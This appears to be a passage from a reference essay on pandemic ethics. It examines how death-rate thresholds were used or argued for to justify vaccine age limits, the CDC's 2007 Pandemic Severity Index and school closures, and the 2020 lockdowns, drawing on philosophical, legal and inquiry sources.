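Some people give more weight to harms they cause than to harms they fail to prevent. Applying the same weighting to the vaccination programme can raise its age limit. At March's infection rate, the AstraZeneca vaccine prevented about 3 admissions for each clot it caused among people in their thirties, 11 among those in their forties and 26 among those in their fifties. If a clot caused by the programme counts ten times as much as an admission it fails to prevent, the limit rises from 30 to 40. If it counts thirty times as much, the limit rises to 60. At the winter peak, either weight would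 put the limit back at 30, so the limit still depends on the infection rate even with the extra weight.

Some weights are clearly too high. If we counted each clot a thousand times, as some people do when they say that torturing one person is justified only if it saves a thousand lives, nobody under 70 should have had the vaccine even at the peak. Counting deaths caused by the programme twenty times could explain the American decision about RotaShield. But on the worst assumptions above, it would also forbid the vaccine in poorer countries, and about 1,650 lives per million children would be lost.

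The weight should be much lower for vaccines than for torture because nobody harms the recipients in order to help others. A 65-year-old who takes the AstraZeneca vaccine improves their own chances, and can refuse it. A 25-year-old who takes it when infections are low benefits less and accepts a risk mainly to protect other people. For this group, it seems right to require a clear margin of benefit, or at least full information and a free choice.

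Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), writing about capital punishment, doubted that governments can rely at all on the difference between causing deaths and failing to prevent them. Unlike a private citizen, who can stay out of a matter, a government always has some policy, so a health ministry that withholds a vaccine has chosen the deaths that follow. This argument is strong where the ministry controls the supply, as it did with Covid vaccines. But it doesn't show that the state owes the same thing to the people a vaccine kills and the people who die without it.

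Britain pays compensation to people whom vaccines seriously disable and to the families of those they kill. Evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) listed 148 successful claims over Covid vaccines, nearly all for the AstraZeneca vaccine. In April 2026 the Inquiry concluded that the government has a responsibility to support these people properly, according to *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026) by Leigh Day, a law firm that represents claimants. If any Danes died of Covid because of the three-week delay, nobody knows who they were, and their families can't make a claim.

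## Pandemic plans that tied restrictions to the death rate

British officials set their vaccine age limits during an epidemic, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to settle in advance which restrictions a future pandemic would justify. Its *Interim Pre-Pandemic Planning Guidance*, published in February 2007, introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which sorted influenza pandemics into five categories by their case fatality ratio, the proportion of people with the illness who die. The guidance recommended restrictions for each category, making an unusually explicit link between mortality and loss of liberty.

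CDC assumed that 30 per cent of Americans would fall ill if nobody did anything to slow the disease. In a population of 300 million that is 90 million people, so if 1 per cent of them die, the number of deaths is

90,000,000 × 0.01 = 900,000.

The table combines this calculation with the cut-offs listed in CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007).

| Category | Share of the sick who die | Projected US deaths | Longest school closure to plan for |
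|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 90,000 | None |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | 12 weeks |

In every category, CDC would ask sick people to stay at home. In Categories 4 and 5, it would also ask the rest of the household to stay at home for a week, schools and nurseries to send children home, and adults to keep apart by cancelling large gatherings and changing how they worked. In Categories 2 and 3, local officials would decide whether to add these measures. Isolation and quarantine were to be voluntary, so the plan was much milder than the stay-at-home orders of 2020.

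The category determined which measures to use, but not when to start. CDC warned that estimates of mortality alone were not a suitable trigger, and advised each state to act once it had confirmed a cluster of cases spreading between households. Influenza cases can double every three days. At that rate, if 1 per cent of the sick die two weeks after falling ill, a state that counts its hundredth death had 10,000 cases two weeks earlier and has had about 250,000 by now. In a state of 10 million people, that is 2.5 per cent of the population, and CDC's models suggested that restrictions rapidly lose their effect once more than 1 per cent have been ill. Martin Cetron, one of the plan's main architects, told Healio (2007) that officials in 1918 had waited until the deaths were insufferable. The index therefore depends on a forecast, because most of the deaths haven't happened yet when a state needs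 to act.

### Where the cut-offs came from

Planners studied the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, ran computer models, and consulted experts and focus groups. CDC director Julie Gerberding said in CDC's *Update on Pandemic Flu Preparedness* (2007) that the planners had borrowed the idea of categories from hurricanes because everyone already understood that a Category 5 storm was much worse than a Category 1.

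CDC placed the 1918 pandemic in Category 5 and the two later pandemics in Category 2. California Healthline's *Flu Outbreak Plans Draw on Warning Model Used for Hurricanes* (2007) gives the case fatality ratios as 2.2 per cent for 1918 and 0.5 per cent for the others. The scale separates a catastrophe from a bad flu season, but a line anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2 per cent would have done that. CDC published no calculation showing that closing schools for twelve weeks becomes worthwhile at 1 per cent rather than at 0.7 or 1.5, and its cut-offs, like HSE's limits, are round numbers.

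The estimated ratios for past pandemics have also changed. Estimates cited in *A model-based economic analysis of pre-pandemic influenza vaccination cost-effectiveness* range from 0.74 to 1.8 per cent for 1918, and from 0.03 to 0.26 per cent for 1957 and 1968. The CDC later estimated 0.05 per cent for 1968. On these figures, 1918 belongs in Category 3 or 4, and 1968 in Category 1, where schools stay open. If the lowest estimate for 1918 is right, the plan would have called for closing schools for at most four weeks if that pandemic were repeated.

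CDC said that it had weighed the likely benefits of each measure against its knock-on effects, such as parents missing work. If so, the cut-offs should lie near the death rates at which the benefits begin to outweigh the harms. *Cost effectiveness of preemptive school closures to mitigate pandemic influenza outbreaks*, a later study sponsored by CDC, allows a rough check. It modelled a pandemic like that of 1957, in which closing schools for 8 to 12 weeks prevented between 105,000 and 156,000 deaths, at a net cost of $660,000 to $841,000 per death prevented. American regulators value preventing a death at between $4.6 million and $15 million, so the benefits of the long closures far exceeded their cost.

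Dividing the deaths prevented by the cases prevented gives a fatality ratio of about 0.33 per cent. That is Category 2, where CDC's plan had stopped at four weeks. If closures prevent the same share of infections however deadly the disease is, then even at the lowest value of a life the crossover point for a long closure is about

0.33% × 0.84 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.06%.

For the crossover to lie at 1 per cent, closing schools would have to cost nearly twenty times what the study estimated. Someone might argue that it does, because months away from friends and teachers harm children in ways that are hard to price. CDC also feared that people would tire of long closures and stop complying. But neither is a reason to put the line at 1 per cent in particular.

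### A disease at 0.9 per cent and one at 1.1

Suppose a new influenza kills 0.9 per cent of the people who fall ill. On CDC's assumptions it would kill 810,000 Americans, which puts it in Category 3. Local officials may close schools for up to four weeks, and may choose not to quarantine households or cancel concerts. If the disease kills 1.1 per cent instead, the projection rises to 990,000 deaths, which is Category 4. CDC then recommends all the measures, and schools should prepare to close for up to twelve weeks. There were about 60 million American children under 15, so eight more weeks at home for all of them would total about 9 million years.

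The second disease would kill 180,000 more people than the first. But a rise in the death rate from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent would add 360,000 deaths without changing any recommendation. The recommendations change in steps, even though deaths rise continuously, because thousands of school districts can follow a plan with three levels of closure more easily than one with fifty.

More seriously, the ratio can rank diseases in the wrong order. If the 0.9 per cent disease made 40 per cent of the population ill, it would kill 1.08 million people. If the 1.1 per cent disease made 20 per cent ill, it would kill 660,000. The index would still recommend the longer closure for the disease that killed fewer people. CDC chose a single criterion partly because little else was likely to be known early in an outbreak, and partly because differences in the fatality ratio affect the death toll more than differences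 in the illness rate. The second reason usually holds across the whole scale, but not near a boundary.

### What the plan left out

The CDC wrote that decisions in a pandemic should be based on scientific data, "ethical considerations", the public's view and common sense. It asked officials to follow ethical principles when quarantining people and to prevent stigma. It gave much more space to practical burdens, such as the roughly 2 million children who would have a major problem if they lost free school meals, and the 57 per cent of people in a national poll who expected serious financial problems after a month off work. The plan does not discuss civil liberties as such, or how many deaths would justify restricting them.

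CDC consulted about 260 citizens in four cities and a panel of 50 representatives of affected groups, and around two-thirds supported all the measures for a severe pandemic. The participants didn't know whether they would fall ill or lose their jobs, so their agreement has some of the force of the agreement among Wonnell's strangers before the lot is drawn. But they considered only one scenario, a severe one, so their answers are little evidence of where the line should be, and about a third of them didn't support the whole package.

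Euzebiusz Jamrozik, a bioethicist at Oxford, lists the principles that a fuller account would have needed (Jamrozik 2022, *Public health ethics*). They include proportionality, which requires a restriction's benefits to outweigh its burdens, and the least restrictive alternative, which requires officials to choose the mildest of equally effective measures. The index is an attempt at proportionality, but it can't identify the least restrictive alternative because that depends on how a particular virus spreads. Jamrozik thinks that plans before 2020 generally allowed school closures for several weeks at most. The CDC's twelve weeks is considerably longer.

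### The 2009 pandemic

A new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in the spring of 2009. After reports from Mexico of deaths among previously healthy young adults, CDC advised American communities with confirmed cases to consider closing schools and nurseries. It withdrew the advice within days because most American cases proved mild. Epidemiologists who studied the Mexican outbreak that spring estimated that 0.4 per cent of infected people had died, but thought the figure could be between 0.3 and 1.8 per cent, a range that included Categories 2, 3 and 4. About 61 million Americans eventually fell ill and about 12,500 died, a ratio of 0.02 per cent, or a fifth of the lowest cut-off.

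Early ratios can be too low or too high. In the example of the state with 100 deaths, 250,000 people have fallen ill, so dividing deaths by cases gives 0.04 per cent, which is Category 1. The true ratio is 1 per cent, and the early figure is too low because most of the people who will die are still alive. If doctors have recognised only the 5,000 worst cases, the same division gives 2 per cent, which is Category 5. Even without these errors, chance would make it hard to classify a disease near a boundary. To be reasonably sure that a ratio of 0.9 per cent is below 1 per cent, researchers would have to follow about 35,000 patients until they recovered or died, but CDC had hoped to classify a pandemic from its first small clusters.

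One response was to extend the index. *The Cost Effectiveness of Pandemic Influenza Interventions* added a sixth category, below the other five, to fit the 2009 pandemic. That would help with a disease known to be mild, but in April 2009 nobody knew whether the new flu was mild.

CDC instead changed its method in 2013 with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which grades a pandemic on two scales. One covers clinical severity, using the fatality ratio, the share of patients who need hospital treatment, and the share of hospital patients who die. The other covers how easily the virus spreads, using evidence such as how many people catch it from someone in their household. The framework therefore accounts for a disease that kills a smaller share of a much larger number of people, and an error in one measure matters less. CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza*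 (2017) then replaced the 2007 plan. State and local officials now decide on school closures and cancelled events according to local conditions, with CDC's assessment of severity as guidance, and no fatality ratio by itself determines how many weeks the measures last.

Even several measures can hide differences between age groups. Prevent Epidemics (2020) applied the framework to Covid-19 that March and suggested that the pandemic might be mild for children but severe for people over 60, so an average for the whole population would have described neither group.

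### Deciding in advance or case by case

The case for a published number is partly practical, because parents can arrange childcare and employers can plan for absences if they know what a Category 4 pandemic would mean. CDC expected most communities to impose such measures eventually, as they had in 1918, and thought that doing so late and without coordination would be about as disruptive and save fewer lives. Cetron told CIDRAP News that planning would be hard but that improvising "on the fly" would be much harder.

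Setting a threshold before a pandemic can also restrain officials, because the people who choose it aren't frightened by the latest death toll and have no emergency to exploit. It can also press a governor to act when he or she is delaying because closing schools is unpopular. The exact threshold would still be a choice within a range, as in Ellis's legal model, but that matters less if everyone knew about it beforehand.

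CDC's index was a weak restraint, though. The director of CDC would have assigned the category, and if the estimated fatality ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent, the director could have picked a figure in that range that led to either four or twelve weeks of closure. The index still had some advantage, because outside researchers can check a fatality ratio, as they did within weeks in 2009, more easily than an official's statement that the situation is grave.

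Case-by-case judgement is better suited to surprises. According to Relias Media's *Hurricane H5N1?*, Cetron said that each past pandemic "threw us curve balls". Officials who can use their judgement can take into account that a virus spares children, or that a town's hospital is already full. They can also be wrong, which is difficult to show without a published standard.

I think the plan's time limits were more useful than its cut-offs. If local officials in Category 3 chose to close schools, closures of up to four weeks would be possible on either side of the 1 per cent line, so the line would matter most from the fifth week, when researchers would have followed far more patients. The cost-effectiveness study also supports time limits. Closing individual schools for two weeks at a time cost the least per year of life saved, and the study concluded that short closures make sense at the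 start of an outbreak while officials find out how dangerous the virus is. A rule could require every closure to lapse after a few weeks unless officials publish a new estimate showing that the death rate is above the threshold. Officials would then use the estimate to justify continuing a restriction, so it wouldn't have to be accurate on the first day.

A rule that ties restrictions to the death rate needs legal force. The CDC's recommendations were not binding, so a governor who closed schools for three months at a death rate of 0.2 per cent would not have had to explain why. Jamrozik argues that in 2020 many governments adopted policies that their own earlier norms would have ruled out.

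## Lockdown in 2020: whether expected deaths could override liberty

Before 2020, "lockdown" was mainly a prison term, and Jamrozik points out that pandemic planners didn't use it. By early April 2020, governments had put more than half of the world's people under full or partial lockdown. Many of those governments accept that people have a right to leave home, go to work and see their friends. If this right is a constraint, a lockdown has to prevent enough deaths to override it, not just do slightly more good than harm, and somebody has to say how many deaths are enough.

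### What British ministers knew in March 2020

Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, put China's infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, at 0.66 per cent. People often quote this figure in discussions of the British lockdown, but Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, adjusted it for Britain's older population and got 0.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4. The risk rose steeply with age, from about 1 in 3,000 for infected people in their twenties to about 1 in 11 for those over 80.

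Ferguson's team, at Imperial College London, published its projections on 16 March. If nobody did anything to slow the epidemic, which the team thought unlikely because people would change their behaviour anyway, 81 per cent of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others would halve the deaths, but patients would still need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The team therefore preferred "suppression", cutting contact between people until each infected person infects fewer than one other. It said it was not considering the ethical or economic implications.

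Schools closed on 20 March. On 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people to stay at home, and the law enforcing this took effect three days later.

The case for suppression rested on preventing roughly 200,000 deaths, not 510,000, because ministers could have chosen milder measures, which were projected to leave about 250,000 deaths. With all the modelled measures in place, the most pessimistic projection was 48,000 deaths over two years, according to van Basshuysen and White (2021) in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*.

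*When is Lockdown Justified?* (White, van Basshuysen and Frisch, 2021) explains that the government's scientific advisers were especially worried about hospitals running out of beds. Hospital capacity makes a better threshold than a round number of deaths, because once the beds run out, patients whom doctors could have saved begin to die, including people with heart attacks and injuries. The Imperial team left these extra deaths out of its estimate of 510,000 deaths.

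But the number of beds depends on what earlier governments spent. Britain had about 4,100 intensive care beds with ventilators before hospitals added more, and at the April peak patients filled about 3,900 beds in England alone. If Britain had built twice as many, the same epidemic would have reached this threshold later or not at all. The standard of care also falls gradually as wards fill up. In *Covid heterodoxy in three layers*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the argument is reasonable in principle and might justify slowing infections for a while as hospitals expand. He complains that people later used it to justify any amount of restriction for very long periods.

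### A presumption that a disaster can defeat

In *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown*, the philosophers Samuel Director and Christopher Freiman start from a presumption of liberty, the principle that the state must justify any restriction and needs a stronger case for a heavier one. They reject the idea that governments should simply minimise deaths. That would require much lower speed limits and spending the money for museums and parks on fighting malaria abroad.

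They also point out that liberal societies already put some liberties ahead of saving lives. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion. An irreplaceable heart surgeon may retire early, though some patients will die as a result. These cases are imperfect comparisons with a pandemic, because the Jehovah's Witness risks only their own life and the surgeon only stops helping, while someone with a virus may kill other people.

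Director and Freiman's best example is influenza, which is also contagious. It kills tens of thousands of people every year, and liberal states don't impose quarantines to stop it. They agree that Covid was far more dangerous, so the example shows at most that some numbers of deaths are too low to justify quarantines. If 50,000 American deaths are too few and the 2.2 million projected by the Imperial team are enough, the threshold could be anywhere in between, a 44-fold range.

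Even the bottom of the range is uncertain. We should compare the deaths a lockdown would prevent, not all the deaths a disease causes, and there are vaccines against influenza. A country that locked down for influenza would also have to do it every winter. This explains why most people reject the idea, but someone who only weighs burdens against benefits, and recognises no constraint, could reject it for the same reasons.

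Director and Freiman accept that the presumption can give way. They think a moral code should include a disaster avoidance clause, which lets the state override basic liberties when respecting them would lead to too much harm. The political philosopher John Rawls gave these liberties "lexical" priority, meaning that they come first however much welfare is at stake, but he conceded that this ordering could only be approximate. A presumption with a disaster clause is threshold deontology applied to governments, so we still need to know what counts as a disaster.

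Drawing on human rights documents, Director and Freiman set four conditions:

1. The restrictions must last a sufficiently short time.
2. The government must use them only for public health, and not to target particular groups.
3. They must prevent sufficiently more harm than they cause.
4. No less restrictive measure would have a comparable effect on public health.

The number of deaths matters most to the third condition, but Director and Freiman don't say how large a margin "sufficiently" requires. For the invented restriction at the beginning of this reference, the crossover point was 100,000 deaths prevented. If the benefits must be twice the burdens, the threshold is 200,000, which is about the number the Imperial team expected suppression to prevent. If they must be three times the burdens, the threshold is 300,000, and the lockdown fails the condition.

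The fourth condition also depends on an unstated number. They mention an estimate that a requirement to wear masks could have prevented up to 74 per cent of the new infections that followed the easing of American lockdowns. If masks prevented nine-tenths as many deaths as a lockdown, we might call the effects comparable. But if the lockdown prevented 200,000 deaths, the remaining tenth is 20,000 people, and we have to decide whether saving them justifies the extra restriction.

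The first two conditions are about abuse of power. Director and Freiman note that Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used the virus to expand his emergency powers, and that recent American governments have prosecuted leakers under a 1917 law meant to catch spies. They say there is no guarantee that the restrictions will all be temporary. No government can guarantee that, so if the clause required it, no number of deaths would be enough and the presumption would be absolutism. But Director and Freiman claim only that uncertainty about each condition weakens the case, so they treat justification as a matter of degree. They conclude that the near-unanimous support for lockdowns went well beyond the strength of the arguments, but they don't claim that lockdowns were wrong.

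If people stayed at home out of fear of the virus and not because of the law, the lockdown did less economic damage, but it also prevented fewer deaths. A government that overrides a right to liberty can count only the deaths that coercion prevents beyond those that advice would have prevented.

### How good the evidence has to be

Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, use the presumption of liberty to argue that leaders hadn't met the burden of proof for lockdowns. They hold that a heavier restriction needs a stronger justification. A state may not imprison someone without good evidence of guilt, and they think it likewise may not confine a whole population on the strength of bad data and flawed models. They accept in the published version that lockdowns can be justified in theory, and they don't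 argue that milder policies were better.

This standard sounds independent of the number of deaths, but a strict standard of evidence raises the threshold. The plausible range for Britain's infection fatality rate ran from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. If we change only that rate, the 200,000 deaths that suppression was expected to prevent become anything from about 90,000 to about 310,000. If 50,000 deaths are enough to justify a lockdown, the uncertainty makes no difference. Now suppose that the threshold is 100,000, and that a government may act only when even the lowest plausible estimate reaches it. The best estimate then has to be about

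100,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 225,000,

so the strict standard more than doubles the number of expected deaths a government needs. Brennan and colleagues need both a threshold and a degree of certainty, and a critic can call either arbitrary.

Van Basshuysen and White dispute the claim that the data and models were bad. Brennan and colleagues criticised the World Health Organization's early fatality figure of 3.4 per cent, but the Imperial team had used 0.9 per cent. In the scenario closest to what Britain actually did, the team's model projected a peak of about 4,000 occupied intensive care beds, close to the real figure.

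But there is better evidence that the model was accurate about what would happen with restrictions than about what would have happened without them. Keown and Paton (2023), in *Law, Ethics and Lockdowns*, point to Sweden, which closed few businesses and never had a formal lockdown. Another Imperial model projected at least 66,400 Swedish deaths by the end of July 2020 without a lockdown, but 5,721 people died. Sweden isn't Britain, and its government did impose some restrictions, but the gap is very large. One likely reason is that Swedes kept their distance without orders. White and colleagues answer critics of the Imperial team's projection for the United States by saying that it showed what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour and wasn't a forecast. The same is true of the British figure of 510,000, so we can't use it to work out how many deaths coercion prevented.

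### Risk to others, and urgency

White and colleagues defend the first British lockdown by arguing that the usual standard of evidence falls when people are imposing an unacceptable risk on others and the situation is urgent.

The condition about risk comes from the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's view that the state may restrict people's liberty against their will only to prevent harm to others. The harm doesn't have to be intended, so the principle can cover someone who unknowingly passes on a virus. But nearly everything we do carries some risk to others. White and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, under which a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. For example, I may put you at risk by driving because you may do the same to me, and we are both better off with cars.

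You could defend ordinary life in a pandemic in the same way, since everyone exposes everyone else and everyone gets to go out. White and colleagues reply that the old and the sick don't benefit, because they have to shut themselves away and a trip to the grocer becomes dangerous. The risk that hospitals will have no room for anyone also makes the exchange worse for everyone else. They admit that it is hard to draw a sharp line between this and seasonal influenza, which also threatens the old and the sick, so they treat unacceptable risk as a matter of degree.

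Some rough numbers show how much depends on how common the virus is. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has it without knowing. On the Imperial figures, an infected person who lives normally infects 2.4 others, of whom 0.9 per cent die. The expected number of deaths that one person's ordinary behaviour directly causes over a couple of weeks is

0.01 × 2.4 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 4,600. The United States has roughly one road death a year for every 6,500 licensed drivers. So going about your business for a fortnight is somewhat more dangerous than an average year of driving, and we don't ban driving. If only 1 person in 1,000 has the virus, the risk falls to 1 in 46,000. The calculation leaves out everyone further down the chain of infection, who may be very numerous while an epidemic is growing. But those later deaths depend on other people's choices too, and it isn't clear how many of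 them to charge to the first person.

If, as the harm principle implies, nobody has a right to endanger others, a state that stops them infringes no right, so there is no right for a large number of deaths to override. This argument works well for a crowded nightclub, but lockdowns also stopped people doing things that endangered almost nobody. Derbyshire police fined two women who had each driven five miles to take a walk together, but later backed down. The best defence of a rule that covers such walks is that simple rules are easier to follow and enforce. Someone who accepts a constraint on infringing liberty will want to know how many lives the simple rule saves.

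Their second condition, urgency, is their reply to the demand for better evidence. If infections double every four days, a government that waits eight days for better data will face four times as many infections. White and colleagues adapt the comparison with imprisonment, pointing out that the police may hold a suspect for 24 hours before they have enough evidence for a charge. John Ioannidis, a prominent critic of the data behind lockdowns, still thought lockdowns were justified at first because so little was known.

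The same comparison limits what urgency can justify. Police must release a suspect if they still have no evidence. White and colleagues say governments likewise had to keep gathering evidence and looking for less burdensome methods. They defend only the initial decision, and only in rich countries that could cushion its effects. Their argument implies that the case for lockdown has to get stronger over time, even if the virus stays equally deadly. England had two more national lockdowns, and some of its nightclubs and casinos stayed shut for 16 months.

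Rainey and Giubilini (2020), in *Return to Status Quo Ante*, also rely on the harm principle, but they add a ranking. They think most people put life and basic healthcare above freedom of movement, because you need to be alive and fairly healthy to enjoy any other right. If we always followed this ranking, we would lock down for influenza. They avoid that by separating normal times from emergencies. In normal times we balance wellbeing against liberty and other values. In an emergency, too many people would die if governments respected the other values, so governments should maximise expected benefit until the burden on people's wellbeing becomes too great.

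The rule for making decisions changes abruptly when the emergency begins. Rainey and Giubilini don't say how many deaths make an emergency. They say the death toll is necessary but not sufficient to justify restrictions. In their view, restrictions are justified as a way of protecting the freedoms people had before, so a government also needs a plan for restoring those freedoms.

### Whether the number is a political question

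Thomas Poole, a law professor at the London School of Economics, defended the British lockdown in the magazine *Prospect*. He argued that the state has a fundamental duty to keep the public safe, and that free life is possible only within social structures that the law guarantees. He was arguing against Jonathan Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, who had said that people should decide for themselves what risks to take with their health. Sumption (2020) replied in *Lord Sumption* that how many additional deaths would justify taking away liberty is "a political question". Scientists can estimate the deaths, but they have no special authority to say whether a lockdown is worse than those deaths.

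Sumption says that liberty is an important value but not an absolute one, and that public policy has no supreme values, "only pros and cons". On this view, the threshold is the point where the pros of restricting liberty outweigh the cons, and he disagrees with the government about where that point lies. He thought the virus threatened few people except those with serious vulnerabilities, who could isolate themselves. He also thought a lockdown only postponed the problem, so the only coherent choices were to lock down indefinitely or not at all.

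But postponing infections can save lives if something improves in the meantime. Sumption allowed that a vaccine would change the argument but warned that one might never come, and Britain began vaccinating that December. His claim about isolation is weak for people in care homes, because they depend on staff who go home every evening. Coggon adds in *The Values of Life, Liberty, and the Law* that Sumption took a different view as a judge. In a case about assisted suicide, he worried that even mentally competent people might act under indirect social pressure, and treated this as a reason to protect them from their own choices.

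Calling the number a political question is a claim about who should choose it. If several numbers are defensible, a vote is a good way to choose between them, much as a legislature picks a voting age. But a vote can't make a number defensible, and a majority could still choose badly. There may also be little voting involved. Ministers made the British regulations in March under existing powers, and the House of Commons didn't approve them until May, after daily deaths had peaked.

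Poole names no number either, and a duty to protect the public doesn't settle how much protection is enough. Another reply to Sumption in *Prospect* makes the duty more precise by citing Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. A state breaches it if it knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to life and failed to take reasonable measures within its powers. On this view, enough expected deaths might require a lockdown as well as permit one. But a measure can be unreasonable because it restricts freedom too much, so expected deaths must still be weighed against liberty.

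The same article quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that basic rights forbid the state from making decisions that accept people's deaths. This goes further than the German court's judgment on hijacked airliners, which didn't require the state to save the people on the ground by every possible means. If the state could never accept a death that it could prevent, it would have to lower speed limits until nobody died on the roads.

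### Freedom on both sides

Oberman (2022), in *Freedom and Viruses*, argues that lockdowns don't simply trade freedom for health, because infection restricts freedom too. He uses a narrow definition, on which only obstacles imposed by other people restrict your freedom. Under a lockdown enforced by fines, you can still go out, but you can't then do the things the fine money would have paid for. A virus restricts freedom in a similar way, because if you go where an infected person has been, you may become too ill to do other things. Someone who dies of an infection caught from another person loses every freedom they would have had for the rest of their life.

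Ellis thought threshold deontologists had no common scale for comparing a wrong with the deaths it prevents. Oberman's argument seems to supply one for lockdowns, because it compares the freedom a lockdown removes with the freedom it saves. In the first section's example, if confinement removes a tenth of a person's freedom and each death removes ten years of it, the losses and gains are again equal at 100,000 deaths prevented. The tenth is still the doubtful figure, though it now measures lost freedom instead of lost wellbeing. Oberman accepts that measuring freedom is complicated and doesn't propose a figure.

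A defender of constraints can also resist the comparison by holding, as Nozick does, that the state shouldn't violate anyone's liberty, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. Oberman notes that lockdowns restrict freedom intentionally while viruses don't, and that this might matter morally, but he leaves the issue for others. He also assumes that lockdowns work and that voluntary distancing wouldn't protect people as well. His argument shows that opponents can't rely on an appeal to freedom alone, since the people who would die without a lockdown would lose their freedom too.

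Godfrey-Smith comes closer to explaining why some liberties deserve special weight. Moving around, gathering and visiting people are so basic that laws rarely mention them, and political activity and caring for others depend on them. He sees these liberties as valuable political constructions rather than absolute rights given by nature or reason, and thinks governments may sometimes compromise them as part of a larger balance.

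For Godfrey-Smith, a lot depends on how long the restriction lasts. Measures that matter little for two weeks matter more when governments extend them for months or keep bringing them back. If the burden of a lockdown grew in proportion to its length, ten weeks would be five times as bad as two, and each week would have to prevent the same number of deaths. He seems to think the burden grows faster than that, so each further week would have to prevent more deaths than the last. This fits the way long restrictions affect friendships and protest. It also means the state can't treat each renewal as a new decision with its own small burden.

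He adds that police get used to interfering in everyday life, and that this outlasts the restrictions. English fines started at £200 in the lockdown of early 2021. Police in Melbourne surrounded public housing towers without warning and confined 3,000 people in them for 14 days. Police in the same state arrested a pregnant woman at home for a Facebook post about a protest that promised social distancing. He thinks wartime blackouts and night-time curfews restrict liberty much less, because people can still do the same things at other times.

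Godfrey-Smith also quotes an interview in which Ferguson recalled how lockdown became an option. European experts had assumed that they couldn't get away with a lockdown like China's until Italy imposed one: "And we realised we could." Italy's example changed their minds about what was possible, not the estimated death rate. People's willingness to accept a restriction may be a good guide to whether it will work, but it is a poor guide to how many deaths would justify it.

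### Laws that don't name a number

In 1902 the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined $5. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), ruling that constitutional liberty doesn't include an absolute right to be free from restraint. It said that courts could step in if a measure had no real or substantial connection with public health, or plainly invaded basic rights. The board had found only that smallpox was present in the city and increasing, and the Court didn't ask how many deaths would justify the order.

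Under this test a judge can uphold a measure without agreeing with it, so officials have a wide range of choices. That latitude also allowed the Court to rely on *Jacobson* in 1927, when it upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman whom the state of Virginia called feeble-minded. A threshold based on deaths would not have permitted the sterilisation, since she threatened nobody's life.

American judges disagreed in 2020 about how broadly *Jacobson* applied. In May the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to block California's limits on church attendance. In November, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it blocked New York's limits by the same margin. The majority found that shops could admit more people than churches and that less restrictive rules could have reduced the risk of infection. On those grounds, it did not have to decide how many deaths would justify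 closing everything.

The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, interpret the main international treaty on civil and political rights. They allow a state to limit some rights on public health grounds to deal with a serious threat to the population or to individuals. A limit must meet a pressing need, be proportionate to its aim and be no more restrictive than necessary. To suspend rights altogether, the state must face an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Like Walzer's supreme emergency, this higher standard is defined by a kind of harm rather than a number, and it has the same problem with borderline cases. A virus that kills 1 per cent of the population does not destroy the nation, but it may shut down its hospitals and courts.

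British law used similar language, requiring ministers to consider each restriction proportionate to its aim. The first regulations also required a review at least every 21 days. Lawmakers can write such a test without guessing how deadly the next virus will be. But a judge or minister who calls a lockdown proportionate must believe that it prevents enough deaths, without having to say how many. Two people could agree on every fact about March 2020, apply the same test and reach different conclusions.

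Keown and Paton use a similar set of conditions, which the American bioethicist James Childress and others proposed in 2002. The conditions include effectiveness, proportionality, necessity and public justification. Keown and Paton conclude that England's lockdowns appeared to fail them, and that no government should contemplate another unless the benefits would "substantially" outweigh the harms. They refuse to calculate the right answer by measuring life, work and education on one scale. That is reasonable, but without some comparison nobody can tell when the benefits substantially outweigh the harms.

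### Verdicts in 2025

In its November 2025 report on the government's main decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that ministers were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020. It concluded that without a lockdown the virus would have caused an unacceptable loss of life, but it didn't say what loss would have been acceptable. It also thought that ministers might have avoided a compulsory lockdown if they had introduced milder measures sooner. The lockdown may therefore have been necessary partly because of what ministers hadn't done in February. Bellamy raised the same difficulty about an air force that had no alternative to bombing cities.

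The Inquiry estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, nearly half of the deaths in the first wave. This matches a 2021 study by Imperial researchers, which estimated that the earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. But the range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

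Critics objected to using a model to estimate how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved. Two years earlier, Keown and Paton had reported an analysis of deaths suggesting that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began, because people had started to keep apart. If that is right, the model attributes to the lockdown some of the effect of voluntary distancing, and an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than the Inquiry thought. It might still have saved many, since bringing the peak forward by even a few days matters when infections double so quickly.

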